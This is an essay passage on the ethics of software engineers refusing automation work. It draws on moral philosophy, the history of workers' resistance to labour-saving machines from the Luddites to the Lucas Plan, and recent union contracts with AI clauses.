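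3. The engineer has a duty to refuse only if refusing would leave somebody better off.

It follows that the engineer has no duty to refuse. The second premise is hard to deny if the first is true. The first is a factual claim whose truth depends on the project, and the third is a moral claim that many philosophers reject.

Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that refusing is wrong or that the dismissals are acceptable. A thief who says that somebody else would have taken the bicycle hasn't shown that stealing it was harmless.

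### Whether someone else really will do it

Suppose each of the 34 staff earns $3,000 a month, and a colleague takes over the project after a week's delay. Together, the staff earn about $23,500 more than they would have without the delay. The retailer pays that money, and its customers may wait a little longer for cheaper service, so society as a whole gains nothing. But the staff are slightly better off, which means the first premise is not quite true.

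A small chance of stopping the project can matter more than a short delay. If there is a 2% chance that the manager drops the idea when the engineer refuses, refusing saves 0.68 jobs on average. At about 3%, it saves one. An engineer certain to be fired for refusing would then give up their own job to save one on average, which most people would think too much to ask. The reason to refuse is much stronger if the engineer risks only an awkward meeting.

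An engineer who refuses work is also less fully replaced across the whole labour market than it appears inside one firm, because the colleague who takes over has to leave other work undone. Suppose 1,000 engineers build software that displaces people, and one of them permanently stops doing that kind of work.

1. At the old salary, employers are now short of one engineer, or 0.1% of the workforce.
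2. They raise pay to attract another. If a 1% pay rise brings in 1.5% more engineers and makes employers want 0.5% fewer, a rise of 0.05% closes the gap.
3. At the new salary, employers want 0.025% fewer engineers than before, which is a quarter of one person.

If *d* is the elasticity of employers' demand for engineers and *s* is the elasticity of supply, one refusal removes *d*/(*d* + *s*) of an engineer's work, which here is 0.5/2, or 25%. Employers would drop their least valuable projects first, so the lost quarter might come mostly from systems that save very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory implies that workers have most reason to fear these "so-so technologies".

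Coding agents weaken this reply. If a manager can replace a reluctant engineer with a willing one who supervises agents, or with no engineer at all, the supply of substitutes is much more elastic. With a supply elasticity of 9.5, one refusal removes only 5% of an engineer's work. The numbers are invented, but it is fairly clear that an ordinary programmer's refusal prevents less as AI gets better at programming.

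### Beans, thresholds and other people's refusals

Engineers sometimes say their contribution is too small to matter, which is a different excuse from saying someone else would make it if they refused. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but this time no bandit has made a difference that any one villager could notice.

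Glover concluded that if 100 bandits each take one bean from every bowl, each has still done a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to an engineer at an AI company whose work makes a coding agent very slightly better. Nobody could name a person who lost a job because of that work. But if 1,000 such engineers together displace 10,000 people, each displaces ten on average, however negligible each contribution seems.

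The bean example doesn't refute the claim about replacement. A bandit who takes no beans leaves 100 more for the villagers, but if another bandit is waiting to take them, the villagers gain nothing. An engineer who can be completely replaced therefore has a better excuse than one whose contribution is merely small.

Some outcomes depend on a threshold instead of changing a little with each person's contribution. Suppose the support project needs at least five of the retailer's eight engineers, and the manager can't hire outsiders. One engineer's decision determines whether the project goes ahead only if exactly four of the other seven agree to work on it. If each of the seven independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, this happens about 0.4% of the time, so refusing saves an average of 0.12 jobs. If each has a 70% chance, it happens about 23% of the time, and refusing saves an average of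 7.7 jobs.

What one refusal achieves depends heavily on what other people will probably do, which most engineers don't know. In Skarman's conference hall, a speaker assumed that everyone used language models, while several people were probably thinking that they didn't. If 41% of a team would like to remove AI agents and each of them believes they are alone, all of them will keep quiet. One open refusal can show the others that they aren't alone. After Skarman advertised for students to work on Spade, one wrote that its rule against language models was part of the attraction.

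This effect needs publicity, so an engineer who quietly avoids AI at home sends no signal. A public refusal can also backfire. If one engineer refuses, gets fired and nobody follows, the rest of the team learns that refusing is dangerous. Attracting a like-minded student to a volunteer project is much easier than persuading colleagues with mortgages to turn down paid work. Engineers who want others to join them would usually do better to ask colleagues whether they would join before refusing.

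### The chemist who needed a job

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams attacked the third premise with the story of George, a chemist in poor health who is struggling to find work. He has small children, and his wife has to work to support them, which strains the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably pursue it with greater zeal.

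If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that people's commitments make them who they are, and that it is absurd to expect George to give up his commitments whenever someone else's plans change the calculation. If he did, George would stand to lose what Williams called his integrity. On this view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what others will do if we don't.

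The argument gives George strong grounds to refuse, but how well it applies to an engineer depends on how deep the engineer's commitment goes. An engineer who has spent years campaigning for low-paid workers has a claim like George's when a manager asks for the support system, but one who finds coding agents irritating doesn't. In a later post, antirez wonders whether most resistance to AI-written code is really ideological. If that means refusing on principle, it describes George too, and it is an objection only if the principle is a bad one. It is a fair complaint, though, against people who present a principle as a finding about code quality.

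Integrity can also become self-centred. The 34 staff might rather have a sympathetic engineer who takes the project and argues for six months' notice than one who refuses and leaves it to a colleague who won't mention them. This is the part of George's story that favours accepting, but the argument is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants the money can claim to be better than the next candidate. An engineer who uses this excuse should be able to name something they did for the staff that the replacement would not have done.

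### Taking part in a wrong

The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives another reply in *Complicity* (2000): people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much they add. One of his main cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that one crew fewer would have made almost no difference to the firestorm. If people were answerable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be answerable for it.

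This would make the retailer's engineer accountable for the support project even if ten colleagues were waiting to take over. But she can be complicit only if the project involves some wrong. If the retailer gives its staff fair notice, decent severance and help finding work, there may be nothing wrong with the project or with working on it. If it tricks them out of a payment they were promised, being replaceable doesn't excuse the engineer who helped. For people who already think a project is wrong, the argument from complicity rules out the excuse that someone else would do the work, but it can't show that automation is wrong in the first place.

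Michele Loi's view that individual roboticists needn't hold back is harder to defend because, according to Marshall, Loi also thinks that people in general have a duty to be cautious about introducing technology that displaces workers. Marshall objects that Loi offers little analysis for exempting roboticists. One way to reconcile the two claims is to assign the duty to legislatures and companies, which can restrain everyone at once. But those bodies seldom act until individuals press them, so roboticists would still have to speak up, vote or organise, even if Loi is right that they needn't refuse the work on their own.

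### Users, builders and rare specialists

An engineer who stops using coding agents has the least effect on displacement. The AI company loses one of its many subscriptions, and the employer can give the work to a colleague who uses agents. Skarman observes that a refusal at work can sound to a manager like an offer to be less productive. An engineer may still have good reasons to refuse, such as keeping a skill or, in Brett's case, recovering from depression. Those reasons don't depend on saving anyone's job, and they don't show that engineers who use agents are doing wrong. The charge that users are complicit is also weak, because someone who uses an agent to fix a hospital's booking system isn't taking part in a plan to dismiss anybody.

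Engineers who build a system that displaces people are closer to the harm. The retailer's engineer knows who will lose their jobs and can talk to the manager who decides. If an equally good replacement is available, refusing will probably save little more than a week's wages, but the engineer can still raise the job losses, ask for terms, and refuse if the plan is seriously unjust. Engineers who build coding agents have a tiny effect on any one worker, as in Glover's second raid, but they affect many more people, and the workers' employers are mostly strangers to them. They have more influence over their own company's decisions than over what happens to a support team elsewhere.

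The replaceability argument is weakest when the engineer is a rare specialist. Norbert Wiener, who turned down a company's request for help with automation in 1949, was one of the few people who fully understood the theory behind it. If the retailer's engineer is the only person who understands its order system, and a replacement would need six months to learn it, refusing keeps the support staff employed for those months and preserves about $612,000 of their wages.

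Such an engineer can probably do more by bargaining than by refusing outright. A six-month delay would also cost the retailer $612,000 in lost savings, ignoring the system's running costs. The retailer would therefore be better off paying each of the 34 staff up to six months' severance than waiting for someone else to learn the job. The staff might prefer the money to six more months in a job that is about to end, and customers would get the new system at once. The engineer has to demand the severance openly and before starting work, because the retailer has no reason to pay once the system is running.

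## What earlier resistance to automation achieved

An engineer who refuses a project alone seldom stops it, but large groups of skilled workers have fought labour-saving machines since at least the early nineteenth century. Employers nearly always introduced the machines in the end, and the outcomes for workers ranged from early pensions to death sentences.

### The Luddites

In March 1811, bands of English textile workers began breaking into workshops at night to smash machines. The raids took place across Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. Another Goedecke essay, *Blood in the datacenter*, describes the raiders as skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and mostly worked at home. Employers were replacing them with children, women and unapprenticed men, who could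 make cheaper, worse cloth on newer machines. Typically a group sent the employer a threat in the name of the mythical Ned Ludd and raided the workshop if he ignored it.

According to Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, the Luddites wanted higher wages and opposed shearing frames and mechanical looms. Many modern admirers instead share pragdave's view that the Luddites objected only to how employers introduced the machines.

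Both accounts fit some of the Luddites. Nottinghamshire knitters had used knitting frames for about two centuries and mainly wanted better rates and an end to shoddy goods and untrained labour. *Learning from the Luddites* recounts that they had also tried to negotiate through a recognised public body, the Company of Framework Knitters. In 1952 the historian Eric Hobsbawm called this sort of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The phrase fits the Yorkshire croppers less well. They trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and they wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it did their whole job.

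The Luddites won some local victories. Goedecke reports that threats kept machinery out of some shops for years and that some frightened employers paid their knitters bonuses. Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent 12,000 troops. In 1812 the House of Commons also passed a milder bill, which would have made employers publish their wages and restricted the worst factory-made goods, but the House of Lords rejected it.

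None of this saved the trades for long. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) quotes figures showing that Yorkshire had 100 machine-driven shears in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817. By 1817, fewer than a quarter of the county's 3,378 shearmen had full-time work. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and an estimated 225,000 by the mid-1840s, according to Burgess's *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry* (1969).

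Some textile workers did protect their jobs, at the expense of people with fewer options. *Against the Luddites*, by segyges, says that when a Glasgow firm hired women to work small spinning machines, attackers beat them and killed one woman's mother. The firm then dismissed its female spinners and hired only men. The attackers weren't Luddites, but Goedecke notes that Luddites also went round knitting shops to stop women from working.

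### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Hand threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking the machines in the name of "Captain Swing", whom RIT's *There's no shame being Luddite* describes as a figure like Ned Ludd. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, and many rioters also demanded higher wages.

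In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how far threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for mentions of the machines and matched these to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which riots couldn't change. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil affected where farmers grew it. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and also fewer riots. This method gives an estimate of about six extra riots per machine, compared with about 0.4 from the simpler method. Because the estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more believable than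 its size.

Machines weren't the only cause. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which a match can start only if the forest is dry. Machines led to more rioting where landowners had enclosed common land, and there was less unrest near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work.

Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. A 2017 discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that rioted. Caprettini and Voth dropped this result from the abstract of the published paper, so it deserves some caution.

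Farmers may have given in to the labourers because threshing machines saved them little money. A farmer who dismissed his threshers still helped support them over the winter through the local tax that paid for poor relief. This made the threshing machine something like one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies". The labourers kept some badly paid winter work but remained very poor, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

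### The engineers' lockout of 1852

Goedecke compares software engineers to the mechanics who built the power looms, though the historical record supports only part of his account. By that account, better machine tools later replaced the mechanics too. They went on strike and returned to work four months later, when the money ran out. He says their rebellion failed partly because people justifiably saw them as hypocrites, which makes the case a precedent for the consistency objection.

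Early engineering workers shaped metal with chisels and files, a skill that took years to learn. After 1830, employers installed lathes and planing machines that cut metal and needed little attention. One employer, James Nasmyth, moved an unapprenticed man from one machine at 16 shillings a week to six machines at 21 shillings, which reduced Nasmyth's labour cost per machine by 78%.

Skilled men responded by forming a national union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers. Burgess, in *Trade Union Policy and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry* (1972), describes a run of local victories in 1851, when business was recovering. Workers in Wakefield struck because their firm had hired an unapprenticed machinist at 11 shillings a week, and the firm discharged him. At Hibbert and Platt, a large maker of textile machinery in Oldham, the men demanded that apprenticed workers take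 over the machines from "illegal men", their name for unapprenticed operators. The firm agreed to make the change by Christmas. Burgess thinks it wanted to avoid a stoppage while orders were rising and expected to break the promise later, with other employers' support.

The union's leaders never adopted this demand. They officially campaigned against piecework and routine overtime, which reduced the number of skilled men an employer needed. When members refused overtime in January 1852, employers in London and Lancashire responded with a lockout. The employers told the public that the union wanted the illegal men dismissed, and *The Times* believed them.

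The lockout also left about 10,000 unapprenticed workers without jobs. To win, the union had to persuade them not to go back, which meant supporting them. It couldn't afford to, having spent £63,000 in six months against an income of £44,000. Nasmyth replaced his skilled men with labourers and installed more automatic machines, so the dispute sped up automation in his works. By the end of April, the union had conceded defeat. To get their jobs back, the men had to sign a declaration renouncing the union.

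Goedecke is right that the union ran short of money and that men who built labour-saving machines tried to keep less skilled workers away from machine tools. But machine tools did not eliminate the trade. The union had 236 branches by 1861, according to the Bishopsgate Institute's *Amalgamated Society of Engineers, Machinists, Millwrights, Smiths and Pattern Makers*. Engineers in Sunderland struck for a nine-hour day in 1871 and won in about four weeks, as Brown recounts in *Fighting for the Nine Hour Day*.

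There is also little sign that hypocrisy cost the engineers the dispute. Burgess attributes the defeat to money, replacement workers and a public that sided with employers' property rights. In the line that Goedecke quotes, *The Times* accuses the engineers of futility, comparing their complaint to the handloom weavers' protest against "inevitable and irresistible laws". Historians disagree about what started the lockout, and the paper Goedecke links to, *The Origins of the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry Reconsidered* (1978), calls it "a bone of contention".

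The case is more useful as a warning against alienating potential allies. Skilled men at Hibbert and Platt spent 1851 trying to remove unapprenticed workers from the machines, and a few months later their union needed these workers to stay off the job with its members. Senior software engineers who bargain only for themselves could have the same problem if employers can replace them with juniors who supervise coding agents.

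### The dockworkers who named a price

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the US West Coast controlled much of how ships were loaded. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules on the number of men in a gang and the weight of each load. In some ports, dockworkers had to take goods off the pallet they arrived on and put them back on it before loading them onto the ship. These rules preserved jobs but wasted a lot of labour. Shipping companies wanted to use forklifts, bigger loads and, increasingly, containers.

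The union's leader, Harry Bridges, came to think that the dockworkers could delay the machines but not keep them out, and that they should give up their work rules while employers would still pay them to do so. In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It let employers change working methods and bring in machines. In return, employers paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. The fund guaranteed these men a minimum income if machines reduced their hours. A man with 25 years' service could also collect $7,920 when he retired at 65, or retire at 62 and take it as $220 a month for three years.

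In *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), the economist Paul Hartman found that productivity rose sharply and that employers saved far more than they paid. Cargo traffic also grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the income guarantee never had to pay out. The union distributed the unspent money to its members, about $1,200 each.

The agreement's guarantee did not cover casual workers or those with only partial registration. The agreement also did nothing for people who might have become dockworkers later, since the workforce was to shrink through retirement. Containers later eliminated most of the labour needed per ton of cargo. In 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that kept them out for more than four months, partly over who would pack containers and whether employers could keep their own permanent crane drivers. Still, the registered men of 1960 got job security and a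 share of the savings, far more than the Luddites or the engineers of 1852 had won.

### Wiener's offer to the car workers

Norbert Wiener, who taught at MIT, had already withheld his work from people whose plans he disliked. In an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) refused to supply information on guided missiles. Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, considers him unusual for making it a general principle that technologists are individually responsible for how others use their work.

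In 1949 a company asked Norbert Wiener whether it should develop automatic controls, and he turned it down. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, and gave the union the technical advice he had withheld from the company. The letter, available as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, describes a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from light sensors and thermometers and uses them to move machinery. Other sensors measure the result so that the computer can correct itself. The same equipment can do a different job with a new program. Wiener thought this would lead to factories without employees, such as an automatic car assembly line, and to an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if there was a war.

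Wiener knew that his refusal wouldn't prevent any of this, because "these ideas are very much in the air". So he proposed that Reuther's union either help produce the machines and direct the profits to an organisation run for workers' benefit, or try to suppress the ideas completely. He would support either policy and wanted no payment. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener expected to look for a company with a decent labour policy, but he knew of none both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the invention.

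Wiener therefore accepted the replaceability argument's premise that someone else would do the work if he refused, but he did not conclude that he might as well do it himself. Instead, he tried to give the people at risk more time to prepare. Few engineers can do exactly what he did. He was a professor whom the company had approached, whereas an employee who gave a project's technical plans to a union would probably be breaking a contract.

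Reuther replied by telegram within days that he was interested, and the two men later met, but they never started a joint programme. Wiener also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. According to Adamson, the leader largely ignored him, and the prediction came true. Wiener said union officials came too directly from the workbench to think far ahead. That seems a little unfair, because a car workers' union had neither the capital nor the engineers to start a computer company, and its members expected it to bargain over their next contract.

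To protect people who lost work, the car workers' union demanded a guaranteed annual wage, which Reuther said would support them while they retrained. In 1955 Ford agreed to something smaller, a fund that topped up laid-off workers' state unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Reuther's union never tried Wiener's idea that unions should own a share of the technology, which Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) revived.

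Wiener's refusal doesn't seem to have slowed automation. The US Air Force began paying for computer-controlled machine tools in 1949, the year of his letter, and engineers at his university did much of the work.

### Whether Wiener was wrong

In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Jonah Sinick uses the hot dog example to argue that Wiener ignored how economies adjust. US unemployment was around 6% when Wiener warned about automation and around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. Sinick thinks Wiener relied on one argument that felt strong, that employers will dismiss workers whom machines can replace. He thinks Wiener should have studied the history of earlier inventions and asked why economists weren't worried.

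Several readers defended Wiener. One replied that he was predicting machines that devalue the human brain, and that automation had so far mostly devalued human limbs. If machines could do any job that a person of average ability can do, and do it for less than a living wage, people could no longer adjust in the usual way by moving into other work. On this reading, his prediction hadn't yet been tested when Sinick wrote.

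The letter to Reuther partly supports both sides. Wiener wrote there that machines would replace labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment", so his defenders are right about what he had in mind. But one of them said he could find no specific timescale in Wiener's writings, and the letter gives one of ten to twenty years, which would be 1959 to 1969. US unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969. Wiener's main example, the car assembly line, involves a narrow kind of judgment, and a worker replaced by such a machine could still drive a lorry or sell insurance. The consequences he predicted were those of a far more general machine, able to take over nearly everything rather than one factory.

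Reuther's warning was more accurate for his own members. According to a history that Sinick quotes, factories lost more than a million jobs in the first wave of automation, including those of 160,000 members of his union. Another reader pointed out that someone who loses a union manufacturing job and finds work at Wal-Mart is employed but poorer. A union can therefore have good reason to prepare for a technology even if it leaves national unemployment unchanged.

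The dispute matters more to software engineers now than when Sinick and his readers had it, because coding agents do replace judgment, at least in programming. That makes Wiener's reasoning more relevant, but his forecast was decades early, which is a reason to be careful about predicting dates.

### Bargaining over how a machine works

Workers can also try to influence what kind of machine their employer installs. Noble's *Forces of Production* describes two promising ways engineers had to automate a general-purpose machine tool after the Second World War. In "record-playback", a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them, so one machinist's skill could produce many parts. Numerical control was meant to make that skill unnecessary. A programmer in an office described the part mathematically, and the machine followed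 the resulting instructions.

General Electric developed record-playback and then abandoned it. Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from the shop floor. He also reports that the Air Force needed complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by existing methods, so control over workers wasn't the only motive. Machinists had no say in the choice.

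Norwegian metalworkers got a say in later computer systems, with a programmer's help. The programmer, Kristen Nygaard, had co-invented Simula, the first object-oriented programming language, which people used to simulate factories and other organisations. He worried that managers would use such tools against the workers whose jobs they described. From 1971 to 1973, he and colleagues at the Norwegian Computing Center worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union. They first planned to write expert reports, then decided that the project would succeed only if union members could act on its results. Local branches studied the computer systems in their plants, and the researchers wrote teaching material for the branches.

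This led to local agreements and, in 1975, to a national one between the main union and employer federations. Employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in language non-specialists could understand. Workers could elect a "data shop steward", who had a right to training and to see the plans. The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees a legal right to information and training, and to take part in designing the systems they would use.

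Noble reported in his essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1978) that machine operators at the state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, routinely edited the programs for numerically controlled tools. Managers in many American plants forbade this, so the Norwegian operators kept more of their craft while using the same technology.

The agreements gave workers no veto, and later Scandinavian researchers found that many data stewards lacked time and technical help and gradually adopted management's view of a project. There is also no good evidence that the agreements saved jobs. Norway's very low unemployment in the 1970s had other causes, including oil. The agreements did establish that an employer should explain a system to the people it affects before building it, an assurance the retailer's 34 support staff don't have.

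### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of parts for military and civil aircraft, was cutting thousands of jobs in the 1970s. Its shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, came from both the factory floor and the design offices. They wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions to ask what else the workforce could make, but hardly any answered. So the stewards asked their own members, who knew the machines and each other's skills.

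In January 1976 the stewards published an alternative corporate plan with about 150 product ideas. These included kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, a vehicle that could run on roads and rails, and a hybrid petrol-electric power unit for cars. The plan also proposed remotely operated tools that would leave skilled workers in control. The stewards wanted the company to find new uses for its employees' labour before declaring them redundant, rather than keep them in jobs with nothing to do.

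Management refused to negotiate over the plan, and the Labour government didn't force it to, though some ministers were sympathetic. The campaign may have delayed some redundancies, but the company made few of the plan's products and kept cutting jobs. In 1981 it dismissed Mike Cooley, a design engineer who had helped lead the effort. He then worked for the Greater London Council, where he set up workshops that gave local people access to machinery and technical advice.

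Other companies later made a great deal of money from heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars, so the workers' ideas were good, though that doesn't prove Lucas could have sold these products profitably in 1976. Management said it objected because it wanted to stay in aerospace, and the stewards could not make it reconsider.

### Blocking and bargaining

Workers who tried to keep a machine out usually only delayed it, while those who bargained over it sometimes got money or rights that lasted longer. That favours bargaining, but bargaining depends on the ability to resist, because an employer who doesn't need workers' cooperation has little reason to make concessions for it. West Coast employers paid $29 million because the dockworkers had been obstructing them for years and could close every port on the coast. The Lucas stewards had a more imaginative proposal but much less power to stop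 production, and they got almost nothing.

Timing also mattered. The dockworkers sold their work rules before containers became common. By the time the engineers confronted employers nationally, machine tools had been spreading for twenty years, and thousands of men who had not served apprenticeships could operate them. Software engineers are probably between these two positions, since employers still need experienced people to check what AI agents produce but may need fewer of them each year.

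Software engineers have a serious weakness in that their work can easily be moved. A ship bound for Los Angeles has to unload somewhere on that coast, while a company can send programming to another country or buy it from another firm. Goedecke makes a similar point about the Luddites, who could protect their jobs for a while by keeping a machine out of the local workshop. Keeping a data centre out of town doesn't protect a local programmer's job, because a data centre elsewhere can do the same work.

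Delaying automation can still be worthwhile. For more than a decade, London's newspaper printers kept journalists from typing articles directly into computerised typesetting systems. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his papers to a new plant at Wapping and dismissed about 5,500 striking workers. This was a disaster for a 35-year-old printer, but one who had been 55 when the dispute over computers began could have retired on good pay before it ended. Whether the resistance worked depends on which printers are considered and how much the delay cost readers and advertisers.

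These cases don't support a firm rule. People remember the Luddites for their violence and the Lucas Plan because it is inspiring, while unions that quietly accepted a machine or kept one out leave little for historians to write about. Because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy in the 1960s, we can't tell whether the dockworkers' guarantee would have held in a slump. Dockworkers on the US East Coast won a guaranteed annual income in the mid-1960s, which makes the western agreement look less like a fluke, but that evidence comes from the same industry. Only the Swing study compares large numbers of places, and it is better evidence of why people rioted than of what they gained.

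## Unions, contracts and project rules since 2023

Most of the recent union contracts that mention AI let employers use it under certain conditions, an approach closer to that of the dockworkers of 1960 than to that of the Luddites. Some volunteer software projects have gone further and banned AI-written code, though rarely to protect jobs.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

The best-known of these agreements ended a nearly five-month strike by American film and television writers in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), began with demands that sounded like a ban on AI. Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) quotes the union's demands that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that companies not use writers' work to train it.

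WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under the final contract terms, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the term for the work that earns writers their pay and credits. A studio may still give a writer an AI-generated screenplay, but it must disclose where the text came from and treat the writer as the screenplay's first author.

Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate a bad draft with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. The rule makes the studio pay the writer $100,000 whether or not AI produced the first draft. It doesn't limit how much the studio uses AI, but it removes the most obvious way to save money on writers by using it.

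Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. In 2023 the guild won almost nothing on training AI with writers' work, beyond keeping its right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it. The 2026 contract adds that a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. According to the WGA summary, the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but this doesn't give writers a right to be paid. Members ratified the contract with 90% in favour, and it runs until May 2030.

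Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the screenwriters' deal would be a model for other industries that create content. It would be hard to copy in software. Screenwriters receive credits and a separate fee for each kind of work, while most engineers earn a salary, so their employers have no first-draft fee to avoid. The writers' contract also covers all the major studios, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it. A contract at one software company would not bind its competitors.

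The rule against compulsory use would be easier to copy. It would help the many developers who use AI more than they need to because their employers expect it, but it wouldn't protect them if their employers needed fewer people. The writers have this problem too. According to the guild's own summary, a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs.

### Game studios

The most detailed AI terms for software workers come from video game studios that Microsoft owns. In late 2023, 376 workers at ZeniMax reached what CODE-CWA, a union project that organises technology workers, describes as the first agreement on AI at a big American technology company. ZeniMax promised to follow six principles, including fairness and transparency. It also agreed to tell the union when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked. Microsoft had already published much the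 same six principles for its own AI products, so agreeing to them committed it to little that was new. The duty to give notice is more useful, because a union can show whether the company met it.

The full ZeniMax contract followed in June 2025 and one at Raven Software in August, according to GamesBeat's *Blizzard QA workers ratify union contract with Microsoft*. In September 2026, about 1,900 workers at Blizzard, which makes *World of Warcraft*, ratified the largest of these contracts. It covers software engineers, customer support staff, artists and testers.

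*Blizzard Workers Ratify Union Contract With Microsoft* (Valentine, 2026) reports that the contract accepts that AI tools may usefully support human judgment and creativity. But if a new use of AI would materially affect members' work, Blizzard has to bargain over the effects before introducing it. American labour law requires the two sides to bargain in good faith but not to agree, so a company can usually go ahead once talks reach a deadlock. The clause gives workers time, information and a chance to ask for something in return.

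The layoff terms are more concrete. Blizzard must give 60 days' notice or pay instead. Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026) reports severance of four weeks' pay plus a week for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks. For 14 months after a layoff, members have a right of recall to any open job they are qualified for in the Blizzard units.

Someone with five years' service would get 14 weeks' pay, about a fifth of the 1.4 years' pay that Davis and von Wachter estimated long-serving men lose after a mass layoff in good times. The payment would cover the rent during a job search but wouldn't make up for a lasting fall in earnings.

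The Communications Workers of America (CWA) started with leverage that few unions will have. Regulators were examining Microsoft's bid to buy Blizzard's parent company, and the CWA agreed to support the deal in exchange for Microsoft's promise to stay neutral when workers organised.

Neutrality also didn't make bargaining quick. *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (Grayson, 2026) describes two years of talks in which workers felt the company was stalling. They had to fight to get even long-standing perks, such as free copies of Blizzard's games, put in writing. During the talks, Microsoft laid off 1,600 people and planned to cut 1,600 more. One designer thought it helped that the separate Blizzard units began acting together in the last few months.

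### Newsrooms and the engineers who work for them

The clearest test of an AI clause so far comes from journalism. The contract at Politico, an American political news company, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI that would materially change jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI summaries of live political events, and it later offered subscribers an AI tool that wrote policy reports, in both cases without giving the required notice or bargaining first.

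The union filed grievances in August 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract by using both products. Nobody had edited their output, and both made factual errors. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that after months of further talks, the company agreed to withdraw the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

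These accounts come from the winning side, but the clause did produce a concrete result. The ruling was slow, coming more than a year after the events that the summaries covered. The tools' mistakes also helped the union. The arbitrator wrote that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The employer would still have to give notice of a more accurate tool, but the union would find it harder to get that tool withdrawn.

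Some newsroom contracts deal with job losses directly. NewsGuild of New York says the contract for about 50 journalists at *TIME* rules out layoffs due to AI. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that ABC News has promised not to lay off "current employees" because of generative AI. Both promises apply only to layoffs caused by AI, and the employer chooses what reason to give. Amazon blamed bureaucracy for its job cuts, and a newsroom could blame falling advertising. Neither promise stops an employer from leaving vacant jobs unfilled.

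Other newsrooms are still negotiating. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories, but the union wants a guarantee for everyone in the newsroom, including copy editors and photographers (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Reuters journalists authorised a strike, then reached a tentative contract with AI limits and a 12% pay rise (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*).

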